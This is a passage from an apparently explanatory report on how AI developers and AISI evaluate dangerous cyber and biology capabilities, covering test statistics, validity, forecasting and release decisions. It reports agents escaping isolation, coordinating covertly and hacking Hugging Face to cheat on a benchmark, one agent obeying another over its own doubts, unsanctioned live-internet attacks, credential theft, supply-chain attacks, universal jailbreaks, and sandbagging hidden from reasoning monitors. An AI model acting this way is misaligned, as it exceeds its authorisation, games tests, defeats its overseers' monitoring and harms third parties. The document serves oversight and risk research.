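Overtrust is the hardest of the six to document because, until something goes wrong, a developer that put too much faith in a clean result looks the same as one whose model was safe. AISI has been open about its own failed prediction for Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said afterwards, according to Engadget. AISI had overestimated the difficulty of a test, not the safety of a model, but a developer could easily have based a safety argument on that estimate.

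### Ruling an ability in

A success and a failure support different conclusions, and each needs its own premises. For a success, the argument runs:

1. The model completed the task under certain conditions.
2. It did so by using the ability in question. It did not cheat, remember the answer or exploit a mistake in the test.
3. So the model has that ability, at least under those conditions.

Barnett and Thiergart call such a success conclusive. That is slightly too strong, because someone still has to check that the agent didn't cheat, and AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers can usually check this by reading the record of what the agent did.

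Inferring danger from a test score also requires assuming that an attacker could create similar conditions and that the real task is not much harder. For Zero Energy, this assumption is the weak point. A setup error let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Their goal was also narrow, since they only had to recover a scrambled copy of one administrator's password. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

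Even with those reservations, the result shows that AI agents can succeed where no designer has left a way in for them to find, which was open to dispute before the test.

### Ruling an ability out

Safety arguments more often depend on failures. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what a developer assumes when it concludes from a failed test that a model is safe. Put as an argument, it looks like this:

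1. The testers have thought of every path to harm that an attacker could use.
2. Anyone who could follow one of those paths with the model's help could also get the model to pass the test.
3. The testers drew out at least as much ability as an attacker would.
4. The model failed the test.
5. So an attacker could not use the model to cause the harm.

Because of the second premise, a test for ruling out danger should be easier than the real task. Kinniment and colleagues chose their 12 tasks on this principle, but it is easy to misapply. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, and it can't. That would be reassuring about the gang and the electricity company only if the gang had to find such a flaw. If the model could instead help the gang get in with a supplier's stolen password, the test would have required a harder skill than the attack did.

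How far testers can justify the premises depends on whether they are worried about people or about the model itself.

| What testers have to justify | If the danger is a human attacker | If the danger is a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| They have covered every path | They need to find the paths that attackers would find | The model may notice paths that no human has |
| Failing the test means failing the real task | They need to understand the attack as well as attackers do | The model may manage the real task in an inhuman way, without the skill they tested |
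| Their elicitation was good enough | They need to do better than attackers | They need to get close to the model's true limit |

Barnett and Thiergart think the middle column is achievable in principle, particularly if testers can use helpful-only models and fine-tune them while attackers can do neither. Testers lose that advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Testers would also find it hard to know whether they have outdone a hostile state, because such a state's capabilities are classified. However, a state that employs good hackers may have little reason to spend months getting a model to hack at a mediocre level. It has more reason once a model can do something its own staff can't, or can do the same work far more cheaply.

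They currently see no way to justify the right-hand column. Further training can expose a skill that a model is holding back, but only if testers have examples of that skill, and nobody has examples of a kind of attack that humans haven't discovered yet. On long tasks, a model can also learn from what it reads and tries, so an agent that narrowly fails tests of each separate skill might pick up what it lacks during an attack.

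### How much a clean result leaves open

Even if every premise holds, chance remains. Suppose an agent fails a test in all 30 of its runs. If its true chance of success in one run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A model that succeeds in 9.5% of attempts would still fail every run in about one 30-run test in 20. In 10,000 attempts, it would succeed about 950 times.

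| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

With more than about 30 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. Lowering the limit takes more runs, and 3,000 runs would cost roughly half a million dollars at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy.

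If the true rate is at the formula's limit, an attacker who gets as many attempts as the testers had has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean result is therefore most useful when attackers will get far fewer attempts than the testers did.

Repeated use can also expose rare misbehaviour that a small test would miss. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misalignment 34 times, or about once every 1,600 tasks. A test of 30 runs would miss behaviour that rare about 98% of the time, but a company whose staff gave the model 1,600 tasks a day could expect to see it about once a day. The company can find and fix the problem during use if each failure does little damage, but it may not get the chance if a single failure could be catastrophic. In that case, no practical number of test runs would establish that the rate is low enough.

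These limits account only for chance variation between runs of the same kind, on tasks drawn from the same set. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, but attackers don't choose their targets from it. A developer could run an unsuitable test 3,000 times and get a very precise score that still doesn't measure the danger.

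### Whether the test measures what it is named for

Construct validity is a term from psychology and education for how well a test measures the ability or quality it is supposed to measure. It differs from reliability, which is whether repeating the test would give a similar result. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high are reliable but not valid.

A paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, described by Business Standard, gives a good example of poor construct validity. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but this only sometimes measures safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, yet someone in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Such tests also tend to consist of single questions, whereas a person planning a romance scam could present it step by step as an effort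 to find a partner for a widowed relative, and each question might look harmless. Anthropic recommends judging the whole conversation and failing a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point.

Grading can introduce errors. An AI model acting as a judge may mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if dangerous information follows.

The obvious way to check a test of dangerous capabilities is to see whether people or models with higher scores do better at tasks closer to the harm. There is little evidence on this. In a trial too small to be conclusive, models that had outscored virologists on written questions gave novices only modest and uncertain help in the laboratory. Either the written test measures something less important than its name suggests, or the novices couldn't use the information the models could provide. The difference matters because an attacker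 with some laboratory experience would be dangerous if the second explanation is right, but not if the first is.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that capability tests measure what a model can do, while risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. If a model raised the success rate of some kind of attack from 0.1% to 0.5%, it would add, on average, less than one successful attack if 20 groups tried and eight if 2,000 did. The test result would be the same in both cases. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to use test results in such a calculation, and they list this as an unsolved problem. They also complain that developers seldom investigate how much their models help human hackers. AISI's Zero Energy study didn't investigate this either, because it measured only what the models did alone.

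*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which an organisation must support its claim, rely on the measurement only as far as the evidence warrants, and give others a real chance to challenge it. An assessor would first ask whether the organisation has clearly defined what it wants to measure, whether the measurements support the claim, and which assumptions rule out other explanations. The paper warns that completing a documentation checklist can't establish any of this.

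### What saturation removes

A valid test can stop being useful when models reach the top of its scale. If two models both score 100%, the test can't show whether one is slightly better or much better than the other. Developers also can't use it any longer to rule out dangerous capabilities.

AISI has nearly reached this point with its narrow cyber suite, a collection of separate hacking tasks. In AISI's May 2026 analysis, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they start to fail.

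AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare scores across models and over time, even though the limit makes the scores understate what recent models can do. This is sensible for tracking a trend, but it would be a serious mistake to treat the capped score as an estimate of the danger.

### What defenders of testing can reply

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that failing a test is not, by itself, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. A defender of evaluations can agree that failure doesn't prove the ability is missing but still argue that it is evidence, and that its strength depends on the quality of the test.

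Suppose 50 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. Good testers detect it in 45 of those 50. Of the 55 models that fail the test, only 5 have the ability, so failing lowers the chance that a model has it from 50% to about 9%. Less thorough testers might detect it in only 25 models, and then 25 of the 75 that fail, or a third, would have it. The critics are right that nobody knows how thorough the testers are. That is a reason to measure how often testers miss abilities known to exist, for instance by giving them models trained to have a particular skill, but it does not show that failed tests are worthless.

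Whether 9% is low enough depends on the harm. It might be acceptable for a model that could help with petty fraud, but it would be far too high for one that could help start a pandemic. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues, in the defenders' favour, that people can sometimes justify acting without ruling out every other explanation. The evidence they need depends on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are.

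Defenders also say they never relied on tests alone. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses but still describe it as a key pillar of risk management. Barnett and Thiergart don't want developers to stop testing either. They value tests for showing the latest point at which a developer must act, and they disagree with the defenders mainly about the burden of proof.

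In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and that development halt if the justification is inadequate. The first requirement would take little effort and would have exposed gaps like the one METR found in Anthropic's argument. The second is far more demanding. By their own account, nobody can currently justify the assumptions about models that act on their own, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt any project where that danger was a realistic concern. This makes the proposal closer to a moratorium than to a reporting requirement, which someone who thinks the danger is great may welcome.

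### Forecasting the next model

Developers also use tests to judge how soon a future model might become dangerous. They usually look for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and leave a safety buffer between the two. Google's alert thresholds work this way.

AISI's estimates show how hard it is to choose the size of that buffer. AISI measures a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

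A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(6/*d*) in six months, which is about 1.7 at the first estimate and 2.4 at the second. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 16-hour tasks, sets its alert at 8 hours, and runs a full assessment every six months. The table shows what happens if a model is just below the alert at one assessment. The last row is hypothetical.

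| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Task length at the next assessment | Time until the buffer runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 13 hours | 8 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 19 hours | 4.7 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 32 hours | 3 months |

At the next assessment, the model will be past the alert but still below the danger level if growth follows the first rate, and past both if it follows the second. If the developer then needs another six months to prepare safeguards, the buffer has to cover a full year of growth, which is a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. To allow for the second rate, the developer would have to lower the alert from just under 6 hours to just under 3. The lower alert would be safer, but it would also create more work because more models would set it off, including some harmless ones.

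The estimates themselves are uncertain. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings of real experts on them. For most of the suite, it relies on experts' guesses about how long a task would take. It also fitted the trend to few models, although leaving out any one of them moved the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. These checks make it unlikely that the February estimate was an artefact of a single model, but AISI could not have used them to predict the next two models' results.

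AISI argues that the direction and speed of change have been consistent across models, methods and independent data, even if the exact figures are uncertain. It doesn't present the curve as a forecast. This is a fair defence of using the trend to tell governments to prepare, but it is weaker support for a buffer, because whether the warning comes in time depends on whether the figure is 8 months or 4.7.

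AISI kept raising its forecasts of AI progress, but progress in 2026 still outpaced them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro. Developers therefore have good reason to leave a wider safety margin than the latest doubling time implies.

A wider margin or more frequent testing would deal with one of the two ways Barnett and Thiergart expect a buffer to fail, which is that models cross it between assessments. Neither would help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrived together, for example because a better scaffold improved both. Project Naptime's jump from 5% to 71%, with no change to the model, suggests how that could happen. Some precursors are more reliable than others. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden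 back door. But models learned basic programming too long ago for it to serve as a warning now, and nobody has a comparable reason to be sure that the precursors developers now depend on will appear before the dangerous abilities.

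## Harm caused by the testing itself

More frequent tests would give developers earlier warning, but tests can also do harm. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned that tests could spread dangerous abilities, increase competitive pressure, encourage developers to build models that only look safe, or hurt someone during the test. In 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's computer systems during a test.

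### The hazards named in 2023

Publishing a result can reveal that a new kind of weapon or attack is possible, which may be enough to make a government invest in it. Shevlane and colleagues compared this with the atomic bomb, because some people have said its most valuable secret in the 1940s was that it could be made at all. People can also use a set of test questions to train a model in the skill being tested, and an elicitation method that works on one model may help an attacker who has a similar one.

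Testers sometimes train a dangerous model on purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Some researchers have likened the more inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities to study it, and thought it might need very high security.

Sharing test results before a model's release could increase competitive pressure between developers. A model that scores high on dangerous abilities is usually strong in general, so a rival that sees the score may realise it is falling behind and cut its own safety work short. One proposal is that developers tell each other promptly about unexpected alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold, and withhold the details until release.

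A developer can also train a model to pass the tests, by accident because the questions were online, or deliberately, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests. The model might then behave well only in situations like those in the tests. A developer that never trains on the tests may still keep only the training methods whose models pass. The authors thought this pressure was weaker than training on the tests directly, but that over many generations it could favour models that deceive their testers.

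The last hazard had already occurred by 2023, as GPT-4 had lied to a TaskRabbit worker during ARC's tests. In the extreme case, a badly run test of whether a model can spread by itself could let it spread outside the test environment.

### Whether to publish a test

Keeping a test private makes it harder for people to misuse and for models to learn in advance, but it also prevents most outsiders from examining it. SecureBio and its partners withheld the full Virology Capabilities Test, so someone who doubts that a score of 61% shows real expertise can't check all the questions for ambiguous wording or wrong answers.

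The paper and code for ExploitGym, the academic hacking benchmark, are public. Publication lets other researchers look for faults in a test, as they did with CyberGym's automatic check, but it also lets models read the material. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that gained unauthorised internet access during an ExploitGym test and found the benchmark's paper and code. From these they learned that the published version checks how an agent found the flag as well as whether the flag is right. Many of them had already got the right flag by cheating, so they kept attacking outside systems to satisfy the extra check. OpenAI's version did not include that check, and the attacks did not raise their scores.

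Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private and make sure they do not overlap too much with training material. An independent auditor could also inspect a private test for everyone else, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

### The incidents of 2026

The agents that read the ExploitGym paper were part of a much larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents should have worked separately and without internet access, but they set up a message board, got online and attacked other organisations' systems. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited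 amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents judged the activity unethical and withdrew, but at least one that had doubts went ahead when another agent told it to.

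Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

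Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. That risk matters more for their conclusions about the agents' motives than for the number of messages, which takes less interpretation.

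AISI had its own incident from 25 to 28 July while testing seven models with internet access on and misuse filters off, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone.

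Models took unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely between models. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in roughly half of its runs.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It found the evidence after OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. This suggests that a developer may not learn of such a breach until it looks for one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had since reviewed its models' activity more broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

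### What developers changed

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped the riskiest work and restarted it gradually with stronger isolation. It also extended its monitoring to all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

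OpenAI replayed the July events with the new monitoring. The monitoring produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that OpenAI had expected did not happen, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

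By then OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a company statement that the models use an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI paused training to strengthen the isolation and resumed on 1 October. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", and has not specified what would justify restoring it. Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

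OpenAI's systems are still not physically disconnected. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company kept some connections for functions such as logging and authentication, and that its own testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI says it has since patched these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned whether complete disconnection would be worthwhile, since research teams would have to work at data centres around the world.

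Each change can also make a test less like real use.

| Change | What it helps prevent | What a test may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stored web pages instead of the live internet | Contact with real websites and people | Websites that change, and owners who respond |
| No unauthorised communication between agents | Separate agents pooling their discoveries | Evidence of what many agents could do together |
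| Pausing a run after a serious alert | Further damage | Evidence of what the agent would have done next |
| Training models to stop when a task seems impossible | Increasingly risky attempts to cheat | Persistence on tasks that are hard but possible |

Removing internet access limits some tests more than others. An agent can attack a simulated company network without going online, so that test loses little. A test of whether an agent can earn money and rent servers loses much more. In the TaskRabbit exchange, for example, another AI model would have to play the worker. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI accepts that live access is useful for teaching models to browse. Replacing the internet with an artificial one may also make a test easier to recognise, and GPT-6 Astra already often suspected a simulation in AISI's hacking tests.

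Training models to stop could also make capability scores misleadingly low. A model that gives up on a very hard hacking task might have solved it if it had kept trying, and an attacker with the model's weights could retrain it to persist.

OpenAI could have made the July test safer by leaving its ordinary safeguards on. It later found that running models with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But with those safeguards on, the test would not have shown what a thief could do with the weights.

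Since the incident, OpenAI's alignment training has targeted behaviours it saw in July, such as cheating on broken tasks and obeying unauthorised instructions from other agents. This brings back one of the hazards from 2023. A later model that behaves well on ExploitGym may have learned to behave well in general, or only to avoid behaviours like those it was trained against. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says it prioritises general methods.

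### Did the planned tests miss an ability?

The agents broke into a real company during days of attacks, but their ExploitGym scores did not improve in that time. Someone who saw only the scores would not have known about the break-in. In a 20 July post about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI had also reported failures that its existing pre-release tests had not captured. To Cotra, one of the outside investigators, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

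ExploitGym was also meant to measure agents working separately. Suppose an attack needs three different discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, and the chance that at least one of 700 separate agents will is about 0.07%. If the 700 agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 99.7%. The real gain would be smaller because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, but scores from separate runs could still greatly understate what a group can do.

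The other reading is that the incidents revealed failures of alignment and containment more than any new ability. OpenAI concluded that the July incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The hundredfold fall supports this reading, because ChatGPT's software and instructions make a model less likely to use its hacking skill without permission but do not remove the skill. The break-in is also a poor measure of ability because it was an accident. Nobody fixed the number of agents or the time they had, so there is no success rate to compare with the next model's.

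The July break-in is still evidence of ability, because the agents succeeded, whatever led them to try. It also partly answers the objection that simulated networks have no defenders, although Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within days. AISI's incident is better evidence of tendency than of ability, because the attempts failed. Even the evidence of tendency is uncertain, because AISI could not tell how far the model recognised that its targets were real people, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the blogger Willison. Anthropic's models succeeded, but the skill this required depends on how well the three organisations had protected themselves.

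OpenAI now tests what its strongest models can do as a team by having them try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. In the tests before training resumed, the models found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, though they did find other weaknesses. Researchers had given the models code and hints, so this failure is more reassuring than it would have been without that help.

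## How results reach release decisions, and who can check them

OpenAI's staff ran those tests of agent teams, and the company itself decided that the results were good enough to resume training. It makes release decisions in much the same way. Staff choose the tests and run most of them, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to go through this process with a Critical rating.

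### From a first warning to a finding

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, reports that a few days of internal tests showed large gains in programming and hacking. Based on these results and experts' assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders could not tell how close Astra had come to that level.

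A finding of "cannot rule out" requires less evidence than a finding of "Critical". OpenAI could reach it because it had no convincing evidence that Astra couldn't break into many hardened systems; it didn't have to show that Astra could. This lower standard suits an early warning, because a model can fail a test of a capability it has. In response to the finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

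Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and smaller-scale work had continued under the stricter controls. The company says it had put new safety and security requirements in place by then. If those are the safeguards the framework requires, OpenAI followed its rule. But it does not appear to have published them as a general standard for Critical models, so outsiders can't tell which safeguards would have been inadequate.

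The 1 September finding rested on benchmarks and on attacks that Astra carried out in a laboratory. Several of the benchmarks start from known flaws, so they are weak evidence about the ability to find new ones. The laboratory tests came closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel (the core that controls the rest of the computer). It also supplied ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (further agents that take on parts of the job). Specialists supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the work.

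Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws.

Irregular tested Astra separately and found that it could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. Two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory, plus the flaws from Irregular's tests, are not clearly "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether they were enough. It decided that they were, which was the cautious choice because it risked adding unnecessary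 safeguards rather than leaving a dangerous model without them.

OpenAI rated Astra High, not Critical, for biology, based on four tests of biological design, three of them new. It chose the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. On the older test, Astra ranked altered virus shells by how well they package DNA. It scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Because OpenAI published the new tests, their thresholds and Astra's scores together, readers have to trust that it chose the thresholds without regard to the scores.

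### Which safeguards, and for whom

After OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the release depended on its safeguards. Without external filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get round its training, so about one in 12 got through. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting an answer from Astra. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that block dangerous output, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and restrictions on suspicious accounts.

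Four private organisations tried to break through the safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new methods that got the model to help with exploits, and says it added protections against them. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders worked from an internal report on this work. Outsiders get only a summary of the report, because the details would help attackers. OpenAI admits that its misalignment monitor can miss harmful actions or catch them too late.

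OpenAI began a broad release of Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its scheme for vetted defenders. When users asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attacker could use a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI was in effect making release decisions about two products, and the hacking scores it published on 1 September describe the more powerful one.

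A Critical rating does not keep a model from the general public. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Help Net Security reported that it kept Astra's protections. The rating therefore determines how much protection a model needs, and the public's safety depends on whether that protection works. AISI's first two years of testing give some reason to doubt that it does. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, safeguards were improving, but every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

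### How Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 3 Pro

Google can release a model as below a CCL even though the model has reached the alert threshold. It did so with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, under an earlier version of the framework. In its safety report, Google DeepMind wrote that the model had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tasks and had reached the cyber alert threshold. On a newer and harder set, it completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had not reached the CCL for cyber or any other domain.

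The model had solved nearly all of the older challenges, so they could no longer rule much out, and Google DeepMind was right to use a harder set. However, the CCL refers to added harm on a severe scale, and a score of zero out of 13 does not show how much harm the model could add. A model that could do most of a challenge but not finish it might still have helped a skilled team a lot.

OpenAI treated its uncertainty about Astra as a reason for precautions, while Google DeepMind needed more positive evidence before saying that Gemini had reached a CCL.

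### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the plan because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

A capability threshold could not have led to this decision. GPT-6 Astra was already at Critical, the highest cyber level, so a more capable successor had no higher threshold to reach, and OpenAI already had safeguards for that level. GPT-6.1 Terra, which is also at Critical, came out a few weeks later, and OpenAI said it was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI treated the two models differently because they behaved differently.

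The framework does allow for this, since it requires safeguards against misalignment, and those safeguards have more to prevent when a model ignores its limits. But OpenAI has not published a rate of misbehaviour that would rule out a release. In August it wrote only that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Without a published rate, outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6 Astra came to failing, or how much better GPT-6.2 Astra had to do before its release in November.

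Companies usually have stronger evidence for holding back a model that misbehaved than for releasing one that behaved well. When a model oversteps its limits in a realistic test, testers see it happen, but a model that never does so may have recognised the test. Adding alignment tests to capability thresholds will therefore help companies catch models that misbehave openly, but it will do less to show that other models are safe.

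### What outsiders could check

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes AISI's April test of the safeguards on GPT-5.5. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version.

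Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe, and that a private company was "grading its own homework". He did not claim that the model was dangerous. Checking a repair is harder than finding the original fault. One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard has failed, but to test the repair, AISI would have had to search again, probably for much longer than six hours, on the version the public would get. Testing an earlier version helps the developer learn what to fix, but it gives the public much less assurance.

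AISI was short of time with GPT-6 Astra too. It measured two abilities that could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, up from 48%. But AISI could not complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model could evade monitors in practice. On long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, which would hamper anyone relying on them to monitor it.

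OpenAI's own tests fill part of this gap. When it told Astra to do badly on written questions and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in how well people can monitor Astra among the most important things to know about the launch. The disclosure is candid, and outsiders could not have learned as much from AISI's unfinished tests.

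Outside testers described Astra's behaviour differently from OpenAI. The company had announced that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases when given very hard or impossible tasks. The Michael Dukakis Institute pointed out that the company deploying the model had designed, run and reported that test itself. On 28 September AISI published a simulated test of supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people then install. In that test, Astra made such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

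With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

The two results can both be right, because the tests put Astra in different situations. A rate of completed attacks also depends on how inclined a model is to attack and how skilled it is. If Sol had tried to attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those attempts, it would have completed an attack in 6% of runs. A more skilful model that tried just as often could have completed one in nearly 30%. Astra may therefore be no more inclined to attack than Sol was. But the maintainers of a real software project would care about completed attacks, and they could have learned little about that danger from OpenAI's 0%.

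*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, highlights a similar detail in OpenAI's simulated coding work. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords. In one serious case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages.

### Three levels of access

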